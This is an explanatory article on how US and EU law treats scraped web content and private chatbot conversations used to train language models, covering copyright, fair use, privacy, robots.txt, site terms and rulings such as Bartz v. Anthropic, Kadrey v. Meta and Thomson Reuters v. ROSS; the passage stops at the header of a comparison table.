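# Scraped public content and private user conversations as AI training data: how the law treats each

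## Where training data comes from and which laws apply

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of text. Much of this text is scraped public content, which automated programs copy from websites open to anyone, without an agreement with the author. Some of it is first-party conversation, meaning the prompts, files and replies that pass between a user and the developer's own product. Both kinds are processed in much the same way during training, but they differ in their data provenance, which covers where the text came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms.

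In the United States, most disputes about scraped pages are copyright disputes, while most disputes about user conversations fall under contract, privacy and consumer protection law. No statute or single court test separates the two kinds of dispute. The division results from several bodies of law, each with its own test, that often apply to the same sentence of text.

### What training does with text

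A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the process with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England." Software first converts the line into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "people" becomes more likely after "There are few." It repeats this for the rest of the line and for millions or billions of other documents. After training, the developer could delete all the text, because the model runs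 on the weights alone.

Training a model involves a great deal of copying. According to the US Copyright Office, developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them to other formats and make filtered versions. They then copy the finished dataset to fast storage, and during training the hardware loads it into memory batch by batch. The copies in memory may be too short-lived to count under US law, which requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration." In 2008, a federal appeals court held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was not enough. This makes little difference, because the downloaded files last far longer and deleting them later does not undo the copying. Most of the companies, authors and academics who wrote to the Office on the point either agreed that collecting the data involves reproduction or did not dispute it.

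Whether the finished model also contains copies is more contentious. OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that the model keeps no copies of the sentences it processes. That is a fair general description, but models do memorize some training text, meaning they retain it closely enough to reproduce it. When researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," the model assigned a probability of 20% to "green" and more than 90% to each word after that. Meta cited a study to the Copyright Office that found a memorization rate of about 1% in one model. The Office replied that 1% may not be trivial when the dataset holds over 200 million documents. In its view, copying a model's weights can infringe only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question.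 For an ordinary paragraph by an ordinary author, then, the copies that matter most are probably those made while developing the model.

### The usual sources

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, including its sources, on a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators have been able to enforce this duty since August 2, 2026, and developers that fail to comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Their answers on sources compare as follows.

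| Source | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Common Crawl and others | Common Crawl and others |
| The developer's own crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Commercial licenses from rights holders | "Other": broad partnerships | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations with this model | No | Yes |
| Data from the developer's other products | Yes, such as ChatGPT and Codex | Yes |
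| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |
| Anything else | Material from vendors and hired professionals | "Acquired physical texts" |

Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, has been widely used in AI training for years. Together with other scraped datasets, it made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Developers also collect pages directly with their own crawlers.

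OpenAI's "no" on conversations with GPT-6 Astra reveals little, because the company dated the form September 2, 2026, one day before the model reached the European market, when there were hardly any public conversations with it to use. The next line covers conversations with earlier models in ChatGPT, and there OpenAI answered "yes." User data may also have influenced the synthetic data, which is text that other models generated. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 among those models, and GPT-5.5 itself trained on user data, as the commentator Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Tracing the origin of synthetic text therefore also requires knowing what data the model that generated it was trained on.

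The template has no line for shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated books and papers. The Copyright Office reports that some developers have used them. The Pile, a widely used dataset, included 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing source. OpenAI says it now uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude.

Nobody audits these forms, as Maynard points out, and developers report only whether they used a source, not how much of it. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013" as the start of its crawling, more than two years before the company existed, while its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* dates its data collection from about 2018. More seriously, the template calls for a list of the most heavily scraped domains, but the AI Accountability Lab, in *Enforcement day is here! 39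 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found no developer that had named the specific sites it crawled. A blogger can learn from the forms that both companies used Common Crawl, but not whether her blog was in the part they used.

### Copyright, fair use and licenses

An author owns the copyright in an original piece of writing as soon as she writes it down, without having to register it or add a notice. This is why most of the modern web is under copyright. OpenAI told a UK House of Lords committee that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible" because copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression, including blog posts, ITPro reported in *Copyright spats show generative AI training has become a major legal minefield*.

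Copyright includes the reproduction right, which is the exclusive right to make copies. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts she expresses, so anyone may read her account of an event and retell it in other words. Developers rely on this limit when they describe their models. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships among tokens. This argument has some force for the finished model, at least where the model has not memorized the text. It is much weaker for the training dataset, which contains the author's exact words in full.

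For the dataset, developers mainly rely on fair use, the US defense that permits some unlicensed copying. The developer has to prove it, and a court weighs four statutory factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant copied, and how substantial that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

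Judges weigh these factors together rather than tallying them. Under the purpose factor, they ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original. Under the market factor, they consider, among other things, whether the use takes the original's customers. Training usually copies whole works, which tends to count against the developer, though less so if the purpose justifies the copying and little of the text reaches the public. Rulings so far are mixed. In 2025, two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defense for training on books, and one in Delaware rejected it for a competing legal research tool, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb reports in *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026).

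A license is permission from a rights holder to use a work within stated limits. Copying within those limits is not infringement, so a developer with a license needs to argue fair use only for copying that goes beyond them. Someone who buys a paper book owns that copy but gets no license to reproduce the text.

### Privacy and consumer protection

Privacy law, unlike copyright, aims to give people some control over information about themselves. It can cover a diagnosis or a home address, which has no copyright, even if the person it concerns wrote none of the text in which it appears. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each use of personal data, and gives individuals rights against the company that holds it. In the US, the rules are spread across various state and federal statutes. In its *Model Training Notice*, which covers people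 who are not registered users, Anthropic lists rights to access, correct and delete personal data and to object to its use, depending on where the person lives. The company also warns that these rights are limited and that requests about training data are complex to carry out.

Consumer protection law aims to stop businesses from misleading or mistreating their customers. The main question here is whether the company's conduct matched what it told people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Individuals cannot sue under that ban, but they can sue under many state consumer statutes.

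### One paragraph, two routes

If a woman writes a paragraph about her brother's recovery from a stroke, she owns the copyright and he has no share in it, even though the medical details are about him.

When a writer posts on her own public blog, an AI developer can collect the text with a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot, or download it from Common Crawl's archive. She has no agreement with the developer and may never have heard of it. She can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. OpenAI says it designs its crawler to respect such instructions, and Anthropic says its crawler does so "where appropriate." If she does nothing, the developer still doesn't have her permission. It relies instead on fair use in the United States and, in Europe, on a copyright exception that authors can opt out of.

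Her natural claim is for copyright infringement, but it is weaker than it looks. A US author must register her work before she can sue. She can seek statutory damages, which a court may award without proof of loss, only if she registered before the copying began or within three months of publication. Otherwise, she can recover only her actual loss and any profit the developer made from her paragraph, which for 150 words would be close to nothing. She has no contract claim because there is no contract. Her brother cannot sue for infringement, but he may have rights under privacy law. Anthropic has a procedure for requests from people whose details appear in material from public websites, separate from the settings it offers to users.

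Now she types the same paragraph into a chatbot and asks for help with the last sentence. She accepted the developer's terms when she opened her account, so this time there is an agreement, which the developer cites as its permission to train. Claude's terms, for instance, have allowed training on consumer chats since September 2025 unless the user switches it off, as Open Terms Archive records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. OpenAI also lets users opt out.

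Her copyright has not changed, since the words are the same. But while the setting stays on, the developer can defend against an infringement claim by citing her permission. If she switched it off and the developer trained on the paragraph anyway, she could sue for breach of contract. She could also claim infringement, because the copying went beyond what she had allowed, and might have a claim under her state's consumer law if the setting misled her. The FTC or a state attorney general could act without her. The developer might still claim fair use, but its case would be somewhat weaker than it was for the blog, because courts give unpublished work more protection under the second fair use factor. Fair use would be a defense only to the copyright claim, not to the claims of breach of contract or deception.

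Her brother did not accept any terms, and her acceptance did not waive his rights. Anthropic acknowledges in its notice that it may incidentally process the personal data of non-users through its services, so any rights he has under privacy law still apply to his medical details in the chat.

Each body of law has its own test, so a developer that wins under one can still lose under another. It could defeat the woman's copyright claim over the blog post and still face a European data protection authority over its use of the information about the stroke. Even with a valid license to the chat, it might have to defend the design of the screen where she granted that license.

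## What "publicly available" does and does not permit

In the ordinary sense, text is publicly available if anyone with a web browser can read it without an account, password or payment. The phrase describes only access, not who owns the text or what others may do with it. Four similar terms have different meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | Nobody holds a copyright, so anyone may copy the text | *Pride and Prejudice* |
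| Openly licensed | The author keeps the copyright but lets everyone copy on stated conditions | A Wikipedia article |
| Lawfully accessed | The reader reached the text without breaking the law | An article that a subscriber opens with her own password |
| Free of charge | The reader pays nothing | A news site that requires a free account |

An ordinary blog post is publicly available and free of charge, but it is neither in the public domain nor openly licensed. A pirated novel in a shadow library is also free for anyone to read, although the site had no right to publish it.

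### Copyright law and privacy law

Under copyright law, public availability is not permission to copy, so a developer that trains on a public page still needs a license or a defense such as fair use.

Several state privacy laws, by contrast, exempt public information. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exemption covers government records and whatever a business reasonably believes is "lawfully made available to the general public by the consumer" or by widely distributed media. It also covers information made available by someone to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience. Virginia and Texas have similar exemptions.

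The third part of California's definition could apply to the woman who blogged about her brother's stroke. He published nothing himself, but he told her about his recovery. Unless he limited who could know, a developer could argue that the medical details in her post are publicly available and therefore outside the statute.

### Robots.txt

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, rarely puts its articles behind a paywall, but it earns part of its income by licensing them. It used robots.txt files to tell OpenAI's GPTBot not to crawl its sites. According to its complaint, GPTBot scraped the sites anyway.

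Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated section 1201 of the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Such claims attract plaintiffs because damages run from $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. Courts also disagree on whether the plaintiff must show a link to copyright infringement. Where courts don't require one, a developer could lose even if its copying was fair use.

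Judge Sidney Stein's 2025 decision in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* dismissed the claim that ignoring a site's robots.txt file circumvents an access control. Under the statute, a measure controls access if visitors must apply "information, or a process or a treatment" to reach the work. A crawler needs none of these to get past robots.txt, and Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass." He added that ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires something more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

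Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged websites to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that compliance hindered its own work, and reconfigured the bot to bypass the files. Stein refused the amendment as futile three days after his first order. He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, a robots.txt file stops only bots whose makers have chosen to obey it.

This ruling was a limited loss for website owners. Ziff Davis's main infringement claims continue because OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss them. In *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the decision rests on the wording of section 1201. It does not settle whether ignoring robots.txt can count as trespass or as unauthorized access under federal computer law, although Goldman expects it to help scrapers on those questions too.

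A developer's public statements can also give robots.txt legal weight. Reddit alleges that Anthropic claimed to honor robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit's site, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). If Reddit proves this, Anthropic's problem will be the misleading statement, regardless of what legal force robots.txt has by itself.

### Site terms

Many commercial sites forbid scraping in their terms of use. If a site makes people click "I agree" when they open an account, the result is called a click-wrap contract, and courts usually enforce it. Other sites only link to their terms and declare that anyone who uses the site accepts them, an arrangement called browse-wrap. In the federal courts of California and other western states, browse-wrap terms bind a visitor who actually knew about them. Otherwise, they bind the visitor only if the site gave conspicuous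 notice and the visitor did something that clearly showed agreement.

This test protects most casual readers, but professional scrapers tend to know the terms. Bright Data, which sells scraped datasets and scraping tools, had an account on the social network X by 2016 but said it had since closed the account. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the company was still bound by X's terms because it knew they banned scraping and kept scraping. An AI developer that had read a site's terms would probably be bound in the same way, even if its crawler never logged in.

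Bright Data won anyway. Alsup divided X's claims into those about access to its servers and those about copying its data. The access claims failed because X had not plausibly alleged any harm. In California, trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property, requires actual impairment of the computers. At the hearing, X's lawyer admitted that the company did not know how much intrusion there had been.

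The copying claims failed because of preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state claims that are equivalent to copyright, but a claim survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind. Appeals courts disagree on whether a contract term is enough, as Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) explains. Alsup avoided that dispute by asking whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, and his order gives three reasons why it would:

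- X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, which carries no right to stop other people from copying. The terms would have given X that right anyway.
- Anyone who wanted to make fair use of a post would have needed X's permission and had to pay for it.
- X would have controlled likes, user names and short comments, which copyright does not protect at all.

X could have solved the first problem by taking ownership of its users' posts, but that would have risked its legal immunity for them. In Alsup's view, X wanted to keep that immunity while controlling the posts as an owner could.

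A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, welcomed this reasoning but acknowledged that very few courts have applied it to website terms. The argument would also be weaker against a newspaper that owns its articles, since the first reason would not apply. Alsup allowed X to ask to amend its complaint to show damage from the access, and he said that copyright law should not displace claims that protect users' privacy.

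Reddit's suit against Anthropic relies on both. The complaint alleges that Anthropic's bots broke Reddit's user agreement, burdened its servers and bypassed measures that protect its users' privacy, but it makes no copyright claim. Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was in fact about copyright. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson, who sits on the same court as Alsup, disagreed and sent it back to a California state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She found that each of the five claims had an extra element beyond those of a copyright claim.

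The order decided only where Reddit's case will be heard. Thompson wrote that she "finds" Anthropic contractually bound, but she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Rijo reports that Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain" but agreed that Reddit's terms allow bots on the site and prohibit scraping. Anthropic can presumably still raise Alsup's argument in state court. If that argument fails, Anthropic cannot use fair use as a defense to the contract claim.

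How a plaintiff words the complaint matters a great deal. Ziff Davis and Reddit had much the same grievance, that an AI developer had copied their pages without paying, and both claimed unjust enrichment, which seeks to recover a benefit that the defendant unfairly gained. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim because it was about the use of copyrighted articles. Thompson held that Reddit's claim was not preempted, because Reddit had alleged that Anthropic got around technical safeguards.

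### Paywalls and technical blocks

A paywall with a login fits the DMCA's test far better than robots.txt does, because a reader must enter a password to reach the article. Hacking the login would normally be circumvention, but using a genuine password may not be. In 2004, a federal court in New York held that a company had not circumvented anything by logging in with someone else's valid password. A developer that scraped a newspaper through its own paid subscription might therefore avoid liability under the DMCA, but it would still be open to claims for breaking its subscription terms and for the copies it made.

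Some sites leave their pages open to people and try to block only bots. They use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard for software), limits on how many pages one visitor can load, and programs that detect unusual traffic. In the X case, Alsup held that such measures did not make public posts "any less public." But X had made no DMCA claim. In July 2026, two federal judges ruling within eleven days of each other reached different results on DMCA claims over such measures.

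Both cases involved SearchGuard, the software Google uses to keep bots away from its search results. Google had sued SerpApi, which collects and resells those results. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's claims on July 20. According to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, she held that the DMCA does not protect blocking bots from results that contain no copyrighted content. Google could try again with a narrower claim about copyrighted images in its results.

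Reddit had also sued SerpApi and Perplexity, an AI company that answers questions from web sources. On July 31, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let Reddit's main DMCA claims go ahead. He accepted that SearchGuard controls access to copyrighted work, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports. Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) attributes the different outcomes partly to Reddit's licensing deal with Google. The deal names specific prohibited uses, whereas Google had said only in general terms that it held licenses.

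Engelmayer's ruling is the more worrying one for AI developers. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he held that Perplexity could be liable for circumvention, partly because it allegedly ran the queries itself. Buying the scraping tool from another company did not excuse it at this stage. Reddit still has to prove its allegations, and neither judge's decision binds the other. But if other courts follow Engelmayer, the law could bar bots from pages that anyone can read.

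Canadian publishers Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press filed a claim against Anthropic in an Ontario court on October 6, 2026 (Karadeglija, 2026, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*). They allege that Anthropic infringed their copyright, breached their websites' terms, circumvented measures that restricted copying, and continues to scrape their sites to answer users' prompts. The publishers have not yet proved any of this in court. The Ontario court will apply Canadian law, so the US rulings on robots.txt and SearchGuard can be at most persuasive.

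### Privacy suits over scraped pages

In the United States, people have had a hard time suing over the scraping of their personal details from public pages. Most privacy torts require a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is difficult to show for a page that anyone can read. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court doubted that LinkedIn members who make their profiles public expect privacy in what they post. The ruling came early in a dispute between two companies, but its reasoning applies just as well to a suit by the members.

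Statutes often don't help plaintiffs either. California's privacy act exempts publicly available information, and it lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. Plaintiffs must also show what a developer took from them in particular, which is hard from outside the company.

In *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), a proposed class accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking personal information from across the internet to train AI models. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to file a new one. He thought the original was so long and full of distracting allegations that he could hardly tell whether the legal claims were adequate. It also raised policy grievances that a federal court could not resolve. Chhabria did not rule that scraping personal details is lawful, so a shorter complaint about specific people and data might do better.

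Claims under narrower statutes have progressed further. Clearview AI, which scraped photos of faces from public websites to build a search tool, settled a class action based largely on Illinois's biometric privacy law.

### A post that its author later deletes

Suppose the woman publishes the paragraph about her brother on her blog in March, a developer's crawler copies it in April, and she deletes it in May.

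The deletion changes little under copyright law. She never gave the developer permission to copy the post in April, so she has none to withdraw in May. If the April copy was fair use, deleting the page does not make it infringement, and if it wasn't, the fact that the post was public at the time does not excuse it. If the developer copies the paragraph again from its own storage to train a new model, it must justify that reproduction too.

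Her brother's position under California privacy law is less certain. The developer would argue that the information was public when collected, and he would reply that it no longer is. The statute's definition does not specify which date counts. Even if he won that argument, the state's right to deletion would not cover this information, because it applies only to data that a business collected from the person making the request, and the developer took this from his sister's blog.

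A platform's contracts can add protections. If she had posted the paragraph on Reddit and later removed it, companies that license Reddit's data would have to delete it too, under a contract term that Shopifreaks describes. A company that scraped the post without a license would not have agreed to that term, which helps explain why Reddit says scraping threatens its users' privacy.

None of these rules removes the paragraph from a model already trained on it. If Common Crawl also archived the page in April, other developers may still be able to download it from that archive.

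## Fair use in US courts and the source of the copy

Three rulings give the most guidance on when the fair use defense works for AI training. Two judges on the same federal court in California, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* two days apart in June 2025. Both cases involved books from shadow libraries. Both judges accepted the defense for the training itself but disagreed about how training affects the market for books. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, rejected the defense in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

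### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over the books it had used to develop Claude. Anthropic had built a permanent "central library" of pirated and purchased books. In 2021 and 2022, it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from Books3, a collection that also went into The Pile, and from two much larger shadow libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. In 2024, it began buying print books, eventually millions of them, many secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. To train a model, Anthropic copied a selection of books from the library, cleaned up the text and converted it to tokens.

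Alsup treated the training copies, the scans and the pirated library as separate uses and applied the four fair use factors to each, rather than to the project as a whole.

Judge Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" because the model learned from the books to write something different. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work, and Alsup indicated that the case would have been different if it had. The second fair use factor favored the authors because their books were expressive. The third favored Anthropic, even though it had copied whole books, because training needed a great deal of text and none of the copies reached the public.

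On the market factor, the authors argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce competitors. The authors also claimed to have lost the fees that Anthropic would have paid for a training license, but Alsup held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the market for such licenses.

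Buying a book does not give the buyer a license to copy it, so the scans needed their own justification. Alsup found them justified for reasons unrelated to AI: Anthropic had paid for each book, destroyed the paper copy and kept one digital copy in its place, which it did not share. He regarded this as a change of format that saved shelf space and made the text searchable.

Every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic argued that fair use covered the downloads because it had made them for training, but it had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them. Alsup concluded that the library was a separate use, whose purpose was to have the books on hand without paying for them. Each download replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. He added that buying the same title later might reduce the damages but would not remove the liability.

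He also wrote that pirating a book that is available for purchase is "inherently, irredeemably infringing," even if the developer immediately trains on it and then deletes it. Anthropic had not deleted its copies, so this remark was not necessary to the result and carries less weight than the rest of the ruling.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's decision left the pirated library for a trial on damages, which he set for December 2025. In July he certified a class of rights holders whose books Anthropic had taken from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. A book qualified only if it had a standard book number and a timely copyright registration. Rules like these and the many duplicates reduced seven million files to about 482,000 works.

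The class was still large enough to threaten the company. US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range reserved for willful infringement. For 482,000 works, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not admit wrongdoing.

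Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on September 25, 2025. It received approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, which left for trial how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books. A developer that had bought and scanned the same titles would have owed nothing under his ruling, so it is misleading for Mills to call the sum a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. The agreement also releases Anthropic only for past conduct and does not cover claims about what Claude writes.

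Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning on fair use. Other judges may follow it, but none has to.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licenses, but it dropped that effort and downloaded books from the shadow libraries LibGen and, later, Anna's Archive. Even with prompts designed to extract text, Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

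Chhabria agreed with Alsup on the first three factors. He found Meta's use highly transformative because people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or instruction, while Meta copied them to build a tool that can edit an email, translate a document or write code. The books were expressive, which favored the authors, but copying them in full was reasonable given the purpose.

He thought the market factor mattered most, and he considered three kinds of harm:

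- Llama might reproduce the books. The 50-word limit ruled this out as a serious threat to sales.
- Meta's copying might deprive authors of fees for training licenses. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use. If the lost fee counted, the fourth factor would always favor the owner.
- Llama might help people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less. This is the theory of market dilution, and Chhabria thought it could often win.

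Dilution differs from ordinary market harm because the competing books need not infringe. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of romance novels, and the model's users then publish a hundred thousand new ones. None of the new books copies a protected sentence, but readers have limited time and money, and some choose a new book over an old one. The developer made this possible by copying the old novels. Chhabria reasoned that the statute requires courts to consider the effect of the use on the market for the work, and that this includes indirect competition.

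The effect would vary by genre and author. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated biographies would hurt sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which many readers seek out by name. He was more worried about lesser-known writers, including those who might become the next Caro.

Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because a teacher who uses books to train a class does not create a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. The objection to the dilution theory is still serious. Copyright has never protected an author from rivals who write in the same genre without copying her work. If the new romance novels are lawful, it is not obvious why the competition they create should count against the model used to write them. Chhabria's answer depends on the copying done to train the model, but he acknowledged that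 the question had not arisen in this form with any earlier technology.

Meta won anyway because the plaintiffs did not plead dilution in their complaint, mentioned it only briefly later and offered no evidence for it. Meta's expert found no effect of Llama on their sales. Chhabria therefore granted Meta summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He stressed that he was deciding only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments," not that Meta's training was lawful in general. The case was not a class action, so the ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs. It also left open a separate claim that Meta, by downloading pirated books with file-sharing software that can also upload, had distributed them to others.

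Later plaintiffs can use the opinion almost as a list of what to prove. They would presumably need sales figures for their genre, evidence that AI-written books are taking a share of those sales, and an estimate of how much worse the model would write such books without the copied works. The estimate may be the hardest to get, because only the developer can easily run the comparison.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

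ROSS Intelligence was a startup that offered lawyers an AI search engine for court opinions. Its main competitor was Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Westlaw prints headnotes above each opinion. These are short summaries of the opinion's points of law, and each links to the passage it summarizes. The opinions are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors write the headnotes.

ROSS asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). ROSS then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor. According to the appeal ruling by Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers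 based thousands of the questions on headnotes, which gave them "an easy way" to frame a question. The passage labeled great was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. The memos thus drew on the editors' wording and their judgment about which passage answered which question, the same judgment the search engine had to learn.

ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes where the memo question closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the court opinion. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who heard the case in Delaware, compared the three texts and found 2,243 headnotes for which no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He did this without an expert of his own because, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit quotes him, he was "an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes." In February 2025, he ruled for Thomson Reuters on all 2,243.

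On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair.

ROSS argued that its use was transformative because it never showed a headnote to anyone. It used the headnotes in training and showed users only passages from public court opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that the training step "arguably" made a slight difference but looked at the final purpose. Westlaw used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same. The court called this use "minimally transformative, at best."

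In the transcript of the June hearing, the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Judge Emil Bove repeatedly asks ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, how using ROSS would have differed from logging in to Westlaw. Davies replied that the software worked differently internally, but conceded that for a user looking for a case "at some level, they're the same." He also agreed that ROSS was a direct competitor, and defended this as the kind of competition copyright law should welcome.

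Earlier fair use cases did not help ROSS. Google scanned whole libraries to build a book search tool, but the tool served a different purpose from reading and could send readers to buy the books. In several software cases, courts let companies copy a program because they had no other way to reach its unprotected parts or make their own products work with it. ROSS already had about ten million court opinions and could have written its questions from those, and Brinsa quotes the court's reply that "ease is not a justification for copying."

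That reasoning also decided the third factor. ROSS had copied only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and Bibas had counted this factor in ROSS's favor. The Third Circuit disagreed because ROSS did not need any of the headnotes and each one is a complete work. Only the second factor favored ROSS, and only slightly, because headnotes are published and largely factual.

Accounts conflict on the market factor. Mills reports that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use for AI training wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. Brinsa says the harm was to Westlaw's existing business, because ROSS was building a substitute for it. Licensing was at issue, since Bibas had relied partly on a potential market for AI training data. Thomson Reuters pressed the point again on appeal, as Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* explains. At the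 hearing, Davies called the argument circular, much as Chhabria had.

The opinion's statement of its holding fits Brinsa's version better. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose." She does not mention a market for training data there. The facts she recounts also concern direct competition, since ROSS ran ads comparing itself to Westlaw and some law firms switched. A developer whose product does not compete with the works it copied should therefore be cautious about Mills's broad rule but need not treat it as settled law.

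The opinion is also limited by the kind of system it considered. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was "not a generative AI," because it only returned passages from existing opinions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes new text and serves many purposes, so its developer has a better argument that the use is transformative. But that argument may be weaker where the model competes directly with its sources, for example by summarizing news for people who would otherwise read the newspaper.

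Advocacy groups read the ruling in opposite ways. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders and filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Authors Alliance, which supported ROSS, also thinks the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This objection has some force for the plainest headnotes, because a point of law leaves a summarizer little choice of words. It has less force for the 2,243 headnotes that Bibas selected partly because their wording differed so much from the opinions.

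Lawyers expect the Third Circuit's reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The summary judgment motions in the OpenAI litigation are one such test.

The table shows which side each factor favored, with the three uses in *Bartz* listed separately.

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: scanned purchases | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training | *ROSS*: training |
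|---|---|---|---|---|---|
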